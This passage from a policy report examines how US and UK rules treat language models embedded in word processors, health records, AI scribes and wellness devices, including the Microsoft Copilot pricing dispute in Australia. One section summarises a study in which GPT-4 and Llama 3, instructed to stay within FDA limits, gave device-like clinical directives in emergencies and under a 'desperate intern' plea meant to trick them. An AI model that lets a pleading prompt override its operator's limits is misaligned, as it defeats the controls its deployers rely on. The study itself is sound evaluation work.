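Software companies were mainly worried about cost and delay. *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023), a December comment on the same draft from a trade group with nearly 400 members, argued that the draft treated "virtually all applications as high-risk" and would make it difficult or impossible for agencies to adopt AI. The group wanted OMB to leave out AI that was "incidental or accessory" to a decision. It also considered independent evaluation extremely burdensome and thought self-assessment and more transparency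 would be enough for most systems.

SIIA's members stood to sell more software with fewer conditions. Still, SIIA had a good reason for wanting the agency that uses a system, rather than its developer, to assess the effects, because the agency knows more about how the system is used. The supplier of version C can't test it for a vacancy it knows nothing about. But the agency needs information about the model and its updates to assess the effects well, and the purchasing exemption removes one opportunity to get it.

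OMB's draft definition covered AI whose output was "a basis" for a decision affecting someone's rights, and the final text narrowed this to "a principal basis". OMB said several commenters had complained that the definitions could include innocuous uses. The change makes it easier for an agency to conclude that a ranking was only one consideration among many.

Other commenters thought the draft was too weak and wanted stricter inventories, better public notice and less freedom for chief AI officers to waive requirements. OMB responded by making the officers recertify waivers every year and publish summaries of them. It rejected the stricter inventory rules because existing laws already limited what agencies could publish. This debate was about rules for using AI, and neither SIIA nor OMB, in its reply, addressed the exclusion of common commercial products, which entered the purchasing rules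 later that year.

The exclusion makes good sense for version A and less sense for C and D, but ending it entirely would apply the purchasing rules to version A too. OMB could instead keep the exemption from most purchasing duties and extend its advice about new AI features to cover exempt products. An agency would then learn of the change from B to C without having to test the spelling checker. Suppliers might send so many notices that nobody read them, so they would have to separate minor improvements from functions that could influence decisions about people.

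The *American Leadership in AI Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House in April 2026, would keep the exclusion as it was worded in 2022.

### Language models inside other software

OMB took a different approach to language models in December 2025, when it issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo carries out *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July. The order requires the language models that agencies buy to follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not favor ideological dogmas, and its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers.

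These rules apply to any language model that an agency procures, regardless of how the agency will deploy, modify or use it. OMB requires agencies to request information about models that suppliers have integrated into other software. The exclusion in the 2022 Act has no effect here because the executive order regulates language models and doesn't use the Act's definition of an AI system. Covering embedded models also suits the order's aim, because if the government is worried about bias in a model's text, it has the same reason to worry in a word processor as in a chatbot. A 2026 contract clause would also cover language models inside office software.

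Versions B, C and D contain a language model and are therefore covered, while version A is covered only if its spelling checker uses one. The agency must ask the supplier for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which states what the developer allows people to do with the model;
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data, which often describes training, known risks and test results;
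- instructions and other resources for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

If its planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more information, including bias test results and details of any changes the seller has made to another company's model. It should generally avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's trained parameters.

Documents like these could help an agency learn that a word processor contains a general-purpose model, and which one. The acceptable use policy might also show that the developer restricts the model's use in hiring. But the agency requests these documents to check for truthfulness and political neutrality. A model could pass both checks and still rank applicants badly, for instance by favoring people who write in a particular style.

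The seller of a word processor may not have all the information either. OMB acknowledges that when an agency buys a model through another company, how much the agency can learn depends partly on how willing the developer is to cooperate. Agencies have to add the requirements to existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. For new AI features, OMB again recommends, but does not require, that agencies consider asking for updated information.

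M-26-04 still weakens the argument that common office software contains too much AI for agencies to ask about. OMB had called individual reports on off-the-shelf AI impracticable, but a few months later it required agencies to request documents about every language model they bought, including those inside other products. Requesting documents is easier, though, because a supplier can send the same description of its model to every agency, while an inventory entry requires the agency to find out what its own employees are doing with the AI.

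The memo does not apply to national security systems or to AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they get under a free, open-source license, but they should still check those models before use. Unless OMB decides otherwise, M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027.

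## 2022–2026: General-purpose models in medical work

US medical device law covers only products that their makers intend for medical use. An ordinary word processor therefore falls outside it, even though the law, unlike the federal purchasing rules, has no exemption that names word processors. For the same reason, software can routinely give good medical answers without being a device.

FDA's device rules don't apply to version B of the word processor, which drafts and summarizes, even if a doctor pastes in a patient's notes and asks for the most likely diagnoses. Its maker doesn't have to explain the basis for the answer either. If another company sold the same model to hospitals as a diagnostic aid, the rules would apply unless the product met the four Cures Act conditions for exempt decision support, one of which is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

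### How FDA decides what a maker intends

FDA can look beyond a company's own statements when deciding what a product is for. According to *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an essay from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, the agency can also consider how the maker designed and distributed the product and what the maker knows about how customers use it. The essay applies these tests to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask the chatbot to explain test results or help them prepare for an appointment. OpenAI states that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

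Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, who wrote the essay, think this disclaimer should fail. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask its chatbots about their health, and some will use ChatGPT Health instead of paying a doctor to look at a lingering cough. They argue that if the company hasn't built in safeguards against this, the omission is part of the design and so is evidence of what the company intends.

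They have a reasonable case against a product called "Health" that reads medical records. In its guidance on decision support, FDA says that software giving patients recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease is a device, because the Cures Act exemption covers only advice to professionals. But their argument about safeguards would cover too much, since almost any general chatbot will discuss a cough, and so will the assistant in a word processor. If a lack of safeguards were enough to show intention, most suppliers of office software would be making medical devices. FDA has not gone that far, and the Petrie-Flom Center complains that the agency leaves health chatbots unregulated.

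### The decision-support guidance of 2022 and 2026

In 2022, FDA interpreted the Cures Act conditions strictly. The third condition requires software to support a health professional or provide recommendations. FDA decided that a program failed this condition if it offered a single answer instead of a list of options, because it was then giving a directive. A risk score for a particular disease also failed, and so did a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that some of FDA's requirements had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

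FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on January 29. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compared the old and new versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* and found it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment.

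The biggest change is that FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the conditions except the third. FDA still thinks single recommendations fail that one. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test.

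Small changes to a program can bring it back under FDA regulation. FDA would regulate the heart program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA doesn't say where between 24 hours and the distant future its oversight ends. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) finds a similar gap in the main test, because FDA doesn't explain how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

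The antibiotic program is now legally a device, but FDA has chosen not to enforce the device requirements against it. That promise covers the requirements in general, so FDA presumably won't enforce the duty to report malfunctions either. The developer has much the same freedom as the developer of exempt software, except that FDA can withdraw it without an act of Congress.

| Software function | 2022 | 2026 |
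|---|---|---|
| Lists treatment options and explains the basis for them | Exempt | Exempt |
| Gives one recommendation when only one is appropriate | Regulated | Not enforced |
| Predicts long-term heart risk from ordinary clinical data | Regulated | Not enforced |
| Sounds an alarm for stroke or sepsis | Regulated | Regulated |
| Analyzes a scan or a heart trace | Regulated | Regulated |

FDA made almost no changes that narrowed the exemption. It does now say that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, on independent review, as well as the third, because a doctor in a hurry is more likely to accept what the software suggests. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA already regulated such software, so the extra reason changes little.

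FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how they built the software, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also tell the doctor when information about the patient is missing. The 2026 version of the guidance asks for less detail than the old one and warns against overloading the reader, but a vague description is still not enough. In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developer discloses that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, but not which parts of a patient's record the program uses or what most influenced its advice, so FDA would regulate it.

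A company that wanted to sell version B as exempt decision support would struggle to follow these recommendations, because it probably licenses the model from another developer and may have no clinical studies to describe. It can avoid them by selling the program for office work and never mentioning medicine. Doctors who then use the program for diagnosis get less information about its reliability than they would from a product that had to qualify for the exemption.

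On January 7, FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. The decision-support guidance still refers readers to an international document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance.

### Watches and wellness apps

On the same day as the decision-support guidance, FDA issued a revised *General Wellness* (2026), which covers low-risk products whose makers intend them only for general wellness, such as sleep trackers and exercise apps. FDA doesn't intend to check whether these products are devices or, if they are, whether they follow the device rules. The guidance adds that a product's inclusion doesn't mean it has been shown to be safe or effective.

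The policy extends to some products that mention a disease. A calorie-tracking app can claim that a balanced diet may help people live well with type 2 diabetes, but it can't claim to treat diabetes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, Congress removed lifestyle software with no connection to disease from the definition of a device, whereas the FDA merely declines to enforce the rules against software that links a healthy lifestyle to a disease.

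The 2026 revision allowed products with sensors that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or other measurements without piercing the skin to qualify if they are only for wellness and their makers make no medical claims. FDA had earlier warned WHOOP, which makes a wearable blood pressure monitor, that measuring blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the new policy, a qualifying product can suggest that the user see a professional, but it can't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect people to be confused when a watch displays a message to seek advice without giving a reason.

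FDA considers what these products do as well as what their makers claim. A sensor product doesn't qualify if it gives guidance on treatment or refers to specific diseases. A watch that displays a number can easily meet this condition. Meeting it is harder if the maker adds a general-purpose model, because a user can ask what the number means and the model may well name a disease. The maker would need a reliable way to prevent such replies.

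### Do models follow instructions to stay exempt?

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether the obvious approach works, which is to tell the model what it may not do. The figures below come from an early version of the study, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, released in September 2024.

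The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 as they stood in May 2024. They first told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that, because FDA had not authorized it as a device, it had to follow two rules based on FDA's 2022 guidance. It could only support or give recommendations to a health professional, and its advice could not replace or direct that professional's judgment. They also told each model that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

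Each model then received, in order, a request for advice on preventive care, a request describing an emergency, and a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The researchers wrote versions for five specialties, with cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose as the emergencies. They ran each version five times because the models' answers vary, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request. They counted how many responses contained advice that would make the software a device.

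| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3 came closer to breaking the rules on preventive care than its score suggests, because in four of the 25 runs it began to give device-like advice and then replaced the text with an apology. The models broke the rules less often in response to the intern's plea, which was meant to trick them into doing so, than when the researchers simply described the emergency. In the journal version of the study, Weissman and colleagues added prompts that gave the models examples to follow, and still concluded that the models readily produced device-like advice.

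An instruction alone did not keep these two models within the limits. The results don't show that the advice was harmful, and much of it was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Refusing to give it would have followed the rules but made the models less useful. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, though this is hard to reconcile with their table, which lists "give aspirin" among Llama 3's responses to anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose.

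The study tested two models that are now old, so its rates don't show how often a model from late 2026 would break the same rules. The researchers also tested only prompts, while a supplier can train a model to refuse or can check its answers with a second program. The change in FDA's guidance probably has little effect on the emergency results, because FDA still oversees software for urgent decisions. But a test that asked for a single diagnosis in a non-urgent case might now produce fewer violations.

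The FDA normally authorizes a device for a specific use, an approach poorly suited to a model that will answer almost any question. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the agency could create a new kind of authorization for general decision support, or assess the company instead of each product. They acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to test the safety and effectiveness of a system with such a broad range of uses.

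### What happens when doctors and patients use chatbots

Doctors are already using general-purpose models for diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany told interviewers that they asked language models for diagnoses they might have missed. They typically worked out their own ideas first, then used the model to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The Cures Act assumes this kind of independent judgment, but the trainees were describing their own behavior, and people who rely too heavily on a computer's advice may not notice that they do.

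Patients have less knowledge to check a model's answers against. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people read medical scenarios, then tried to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group.

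These models are also old, and the participants were not ill. But the gap between the two scores suggests that a regulator can't judge a consumer chatbot by testing the model alone, because the result also depends on what people tell it and how they interpret its answers. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. The ranking reflects the judgment of engineers, clinicians and safety analysts, not a count of injuries.

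### AI note-taking tools

Some AI products enter medicine as office software and gain clinical functions later. AI scribes record consultations and turn them into text. Most now also use a language model to summarize the conversation, and some can draft letters, suggest diagnoses or order tests. A scribe may be a separate product, but NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* notes that it can also be a plug-in for software a clinic already uses for its documents.

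The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* on July 29, 2026. Like the FDA, the MHRA classifies software by the manufacturer's intended use. Five of the document's nine examples are not medical devices. They produce transcripts, summaries, structured notes, medical codes for conditions mentioned aloud, and draft letters, all for a clinician to check. The other four make medical claims, suggest diagnoses or act on their own.

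FDA treats tools for clinical documentation as administrative support, according to Covington, though some questions remain open. The two regulators appear to agree about the simplest scribes and the most autonomous ones, but not about those in between:

| What the scribe does | MHRA | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarizes the conversation | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Suggests diagnoses for a clinician to review | Device | Possibly exempt or not enforced |
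| Chooses and orders tests by itself | Device | Device |

In the United States, a scribe that suggests diagnoses can avoid oversight if it explains the basis for them, isn't for emergencies and doesn't analyze images or signals. For instance, it could use what the patient says but not the sound of the patient's cough. The UK's MHRA also makes allowances for software that only gives a clinician reference information, but it counts a scribe as a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses.

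A manufacturer's claims can determine whether software is a medical device. The MHRA describes a scribe that only writes summaries but whose maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". That claim makes it a device, although an identical scribe without the advertisement is not. A disclaimer doesn't exempt a scribe if the rest of the product contradicts it. A scribe with a button for generating "insights" that include possible diagnoses is a device even if the manufacturer says it is only for note-taking.

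The MHRA recognizes that scribes built on general-purpose models can easily gain new functions, and it expects manufacturers to check with every change whether their product has become a medical device. It is less strict about functions that users discover themselves. Misuse and unintended output do not automatically give a product a new purpose, so a doctor who asks a summarizing scribe "What could this be?" does not turn it into a device. Manufacturers should still design the product to keep to its stated purpose.

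The same applies to version D of the word processor, the agent. If its supplier sold it to clinics for ordering tests, it would be a device in both countries. If the supplier sold it for office work and a clinic connected it to patient records on its own initiative, the supplier could say it never intended a medical use.

In England, health service rules cover part of this gap because they apply whether or not a product is a device. NHS England, which runs the health service, requires suppliers of digital products to follow a clinical safety standard. It also tells hospitals and clinics that adopt scribes to keep a log of hazards, assess the effects on privacy and monitor accuracy. It warns that users may type an instruction that makes a scribe go beyond its purpose, even by accident, and it requires suppliers on its national register to build in safeguards.

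These duties extend to updates. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter co-signed by the MHRA's chief executive, tells health service leaders to review any new function that could change a product's legal status. Their contracts should let them check performance and manage changes when the supplier updates the AI model. A US agency has no duty to seek notice of such changes when it buys a common commercial product. How well the NHS approach works depends on local staff, because suppliers certify themselves for the national register and NHS England checks only that they have submitted what it asks for.

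Officials had practical reasons for leaving simple scribes outside the device rules. The joint letter calls for regulation proportionate to risk and says scribes can cut paperwork and free time for more appointments. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said health service organizations, suppliers and clinicians had all asked for clarity, according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026).

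The line between administration and medicine is less clear in practice, because an error in the notes can affect later treatment. NHS England gives the example of an AI scribe that mistakes a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. The next doctor to read the record may have no reason to doubt it. The clinician who saw the patient is supposed to catch such mistakes, but NHS England warns that people may trust the software too much.

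Buyers have also had trouble finding out whether suppliers consider their products medical devices. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reviewed 118 AI scribes sold to UK clinicians in November 2025 and found that only nine explicitly claimed to be class I devices, the lowest risk class. The rest may have been right not to, since many scribes only transcribe and summarize. Under the MHRA's later guidance, a scribe that gives decisive information for a diagnosis belongs in class IIa, which requires outside certification. By August 2026, the health service's safety investigators had opened an investigation into the technology, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

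### Models inside electronic health records

Hospitals also get AI as part of their electronic record systems. The US government adopted transparency rules for this AI in January 2024, in a regulation known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024). ONC, the federal office for health information technology, certifies record systems that meet its criteria. HTI-1 added a criterion for predictive tools, defined broadly as technology that supports decisions using relationships learned from training data.

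A developer that supplies such a tool as part of a certified record system must tell users about the tool's "source attributes", such as the data behind it. This information became known as an AI model card. The government wanted doctors to be able to judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective, safe and suitable for their patients. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals use certified systems.

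This rule handles embedded features better than device law does. A predictive tool inside a record system needs a model card whether or not FDA considers it a device, and regardless of the record system's main purpose. But the duty covers only what the developer supplies as part of the certified system. If a doctor copies notes from the record into a word processor and asks version B for a diagnosis, the word processor's supplier doesn't have to provide a model card.

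About two years later, the same office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the model card requirements and related requirements for managing the risks of predictive tools. The rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* gives lower costs for developers and health care providers as the general reason. For abolishing the model card requirements in particular, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

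A model card may be of little use to a busy doctor, who may never open it, but a hospital can use it to decide whether to turn a tool on, or to find out that its record system contains one. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the model card requirements as narrow but counts them among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in health care.

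FDA's guidance would replace only some of the disclosures hospitals lost. It recommends similar ones, but mainly for decision-support software that needs to meet the fourth Cures Act condition. A tool that predicts which patients will miss appointments, for example, may have nothing to do with diagnosis or treatment, so its developer would have no reason to follow the guidance.

According to Holland & Knight (2026), the repeal would take effect as soon as the office published a final rule, while some other criteria would last until January 1, 2027. In late August 2026, the office's website still described HTI-5 as a proposal.

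## 2023–2026: Office software gains general-purpose models through updates

When Congress exempted word processors from the federal AI purchasing rules in December 2022, neither Microsoft Word nor Google Docs could write a letter from a one-line request. By early 2025, Microsoft and Google had added models that could do this to existing subscriptions, so many customers got them without ordering anything.

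### From paid extra to standard feature

In March 2023, Microsoft announced Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Excel, Outlook and its other office programs. That November it began selling Copilot to large businesses for $30 per user per month, on top of the ordinary license. Google had started selling a similar assistant for its Workspace programs in August at the same price. At that stage, customers had to choose to buy AI, and such a separate add-on would probably have fallen outside OMB's later exemption for common commercial products.

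Microsoft and Google then added their assistants to standard plans. Microsoft added Copilot to its home subscriptions, Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, in Australia on October 31, 2024, and in the rest of the world in January 2025, according to *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, a statement from Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC. Google included its assistant, by then called Gemini, in Workspace business plans the same month. It raised the price of one popular plan from $12 to $14 per user per month. The plan and the assistant together had previously cost $32.

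The companies kept changing the assistants after that:

| Date | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft adds GPT-5 on the day OpenAI releases it |
| September 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft offers Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's |
| September 2025 | Word and Excel | Microsoft introduces an agent mode that carries out edits in several steps |
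| September 2025 | Chrome | Google gives US desktop users an assistant that can read their open tabs |
| January 2026 | Chrome | Google lets US subscribers to its paid AI plans have the assistant browse websites and fill in forms |

Word had therefore gone from something like version A of the running example to version B, with a little of version D's ability to work through a task by itself. Chrome's browsing agent came closer to version D because it could act outside a single document. Both products kept their names, and Copilot customers who received GPT-5 did not have to buy a new edition of Word.

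### What a product lets its model do

The supplier decides what the model in a product can see and do, so a better model does not necessarily make the product more powerful. If the assistant in a word processor can read only the open document, a manager who wants it to rank sixty job applications has to paste them all in. If the supplier gives the same model access to folders, the manager can ask for the ranking without pasting anything. If the supplier also lets it send email, it can write to the candidates.

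Microsoft has offered different levels of AI access in the same programs. In September 2025, it added a Copilot chat panel to Word and other programs for business customers at no extra charge. The panel could work with the open document, but customers still needed the paid license for an assistant that could search their mail and files.

The paid assistant can retrieve only what the user already has permission to open. This limit is weaker than it sounds because organizations often share folders more widely than they realize. An employee may have long had access to a folder of job applications without knowing it existed, and can now find it by asking the assistant a question.

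A regulator would need to check both the model and its permissions, because connecting a model to a mailbox affects what it can do, and a new model might get far more out of the same mailbox.

### How much the models improved

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index of model capability. Two models fix its scale: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has 130 points, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. These are some of OpenAI's scores, rounded to the nearest point:

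| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 159 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 144 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 156 |

Progress sped up in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability.

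Suppose an office signed a three-year software contract in March 2023, when GPT-4 was new. When it ended, the best available model scored about 32 points higher than GPT-4. That gain is more than one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The office might not have received all of that improvement. The index covers models, not the products that contain them, and a supplier may choose a faster or cheaper model than the best one. A customer who knows only that an assistant uses "GPT-5.5" may also misjudge what it can do, because GPT-5.5 Instant scored 15 points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released less than two weeks earlier.

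Cheaper models nevertheless catch up quickly. GPT-5.6 Luna was the lowest-scoring of three models that OpenAI released on the same day in July 2026, but it scored slightly higher than the best model of December 2025. A supplier that always chose cheaper models would still have given its customers a large improvement. The index doesn't measure whether these models became better or fairer at judging job applicants.

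### Why cheaper models spread

Unlike a spelling checker that runs on the user's computer, an assistant that calls a model over a network costs its supplier money with every request, and a few heavy users could cost more than their subscriptions bring in. The supplier therefore has a good reason to sell the assistant separately while the model is expensive. As the cost falls, the supplier can include the assistant in every subscription and recover the money through a small price increase.

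*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. The estimate is based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each benchmark at different times. One example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents per question. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the decline at about 725-fold.

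*The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, found that the price of a given benchmark score falls more slowly, by five- to tenfold per year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on another. The rate therefore depends heavily on the test, and none of these benchmarks consists of ordinary office work.

The differences matter less for a supplier deciding what to include in a subscription. An AI task that cost a dollar would cost four cents two years later at the MIT study's slowest rate, and less than one cent at Epoch AI's rate. Either cost might be low enough for the supplier to offer the task to everyone.

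A supplier can also avoid paying for each request by running the model on the customer's computer, as Google does with the small model in Chrome. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most capable models. Many office laptops have no such card and would need a smaller model. But a maker of specialized software with a small AI budget can give some of its customers a model that would have been among the best in the world a year earlier.

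This also puts pressure on the leading developers, who cannot keep an advantage for long if others can soon match their models for free. Epoch AI therefore expects them either to keep building better models or to excel at other things, such as integrating them. An obvious way to integrate a model is to put an assistant in a word processor that hundreds of millions of people already use.

Cheap general-purpose models also bring abilities that the supplier didn't need. A company that wanted only a summarizer could once have saved money by training a small model for that job. It has much less reason to do so when a general-purpose model can write a summary for a fraction of a cent.

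Falling costs don't guarantee lower prices for customers, as Microsoft's Australian subscribers found. Falling costs may also take longer to affect agents than simple assistants. To fill a vacancy, version D might read each application several times, search the manager's mail and check its own work, so one task could take hundreds of requests. A supplier therefore has a reason to keep selling the agent as a paid extra for longer.

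### Defaults and administrators

Organizations can often switch off an AI feature they don't want, but their administrators have to know about it. When Microsoft first offered Anthropic's models in Copilot, an administrator had to turn them on. In January 2026, Microsoft turned them on by default for most business customers, but left them off in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Where the models were on by default, organizations got them unless an administrator turned them off.

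By October 2025, Microsoft let people use Copilot from their personal subscriptions on documents from their work accounts, unless an administrator had blocked this. A company that had decided against Copilot could therefore still have employees using it on company files in Word. Its purchasing records would not show this, because the employees had paid for the subscriptions themselves.

It is harder to say how many organizations miss features like these. A good study would compare the AI functions that suppliers had activated in an organization's software with those the organization thought it had. GAO's review of federal purchases, the Ernst & Young poll and the federal AI inventories did not make that comparison.

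### New AI in an approved cloud service

US agencies that use cloud software may also learn about a new AI feature through FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, which covers changes made after a service is approved. Under its older procedure, a supplier needed approval before making a significant change. In 2025, FedRAMP introduced a procedure that relies more on notifying agencies and treats changes differently according to their size.

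A new AI capability counts as a "transformative" change if it affects federal data differently from the existing service, for instance by sending the data to another company or using it for training. The supplier has to tell agencies at least 30 business days before making the change, and should let them opt out where feasible. Adding a model to an already approved AI service is an "adaptive" change if it doesn't expose the data to new services, and the supplier can report it afterward.

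In the running example, the move from version A to version B would probably be transformative if the word processor started sending documents to an outside company's model. If the supplier later added a model that was much better at ranking applicants, that change would be adaptive. If a manager instead discovered that the existing model could rank applicants, the supplier would have no change to report.

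This makes sense for a security program, since two models that run on the same computers and handle the same data may pose a similar risk of a leak. FedRAMP also has no exemption for word processors, so an agency can receive notice about a product that the AI purchasing rules don't cover. But the notice goes to security staff, who may have no reason to tell the personnel office that the software has become better at judging people, and the supplier doesn't have to test whether it has.

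### The dispute over Microsoft's Copilot plans

In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million home subscribers over Copilot. After adding Copilot, Microsoft raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. It announced the changes in a blog post and two emails, which the ACCC says gave subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel.

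Subscribers could also move to a "Classic" plan, which kept their existing features at the old price and left out Copilot. To find it, they had to select "Cancel subscription" in their account settings and continue to the next page. Many people would hesitate to start cancelling the program they use to open their documents.

The regulator gives the example of a subscriber who bought a Personal plan in April 2024. In January 2025, the subscriber received an email saying that Microsoft was adding AI features and that the price would rise at the next renewal. A week before renewal, a second email gave the new price. The subscription then renewed automatically at A$159, and the subscriber never learned about the Classic plan.

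Microsoft had therefore told these subscribers that AI was coming. The ACCC accuses it of hiding the option to do without AI, which is a different problem from installing a feature nobody knows about. The 2.7 million figure doesn't measure how many people used Copilot or objected to it. The ACCC believes many would have chosen the Classic plan had they known about it, but has not published a number.

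Consumers' reports were critical in alerting the regulator, particularly to the existence of the Classic plan, and the regulator also drew on discussions on Reddit. Officials might not have known there was anything to investigate if nobody had started to cancel a subscription and described what appeared on the screen.

Microsoft (2025) apologized that November and wrote that it could have been clearer about the plan without AI. It offered to refund the price difference to eligible subscribers who switched to Classic by December 31, 2025. Those who switched would keep the core programs and receive security updates, but might not receive new features. A subscriber who wanted to avoid Copilot could therefore miss unrelated improvements to Word.

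Despite the apology, Microsoft is contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, reports that Microsoft admits leaving the Classic plan out of the emails and the first blog post. Microsoft argues that delivering new features as they become available is "the essence of a subscription software model". On this view, Copilot is a brand name for a changing set of features rather than a separate AI product inserted into the subscription. Microsoft describes Classic as a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave, and cites a January 2025 blog post that did mention the plan.

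Maddocks thinks the argument about subscriptions will have trouble in court, because it explains why Microsoft added Copilot but not why the company didn't mention a cheaper option when it told people their choices. Microsoft also let users disable Copilot from January 2025, but Maddocks doubts that this would make up for a misleading email. The court had not ruled when Maddocks published its analysis in July 2026.

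Microsoft's argument poses a problem for exemptions that depend on a product's type. If customers are paying for a product that constantly changes, the label "word processor" is a less reliable guide to what they will have next year. The argument could still help a supplier seeking an exemption, because Word remains a word processor if the assistant is just another feature. However, Microsoft was able to sell the same programs without Copilot and to let users turn it off, which suggests that lawmakers could impose duties on an assistant alone. The Australian court doesn't have to decide any of this, since the case is about what Microsoft told its customers.

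The case also doesn't cover business subscriptions. Consumer law can require a supplier to be honest about prices and options, which may help people notice a new AI feature, but it doesn't require the supplier to test what the feature does when a manager uses it to choose employees.

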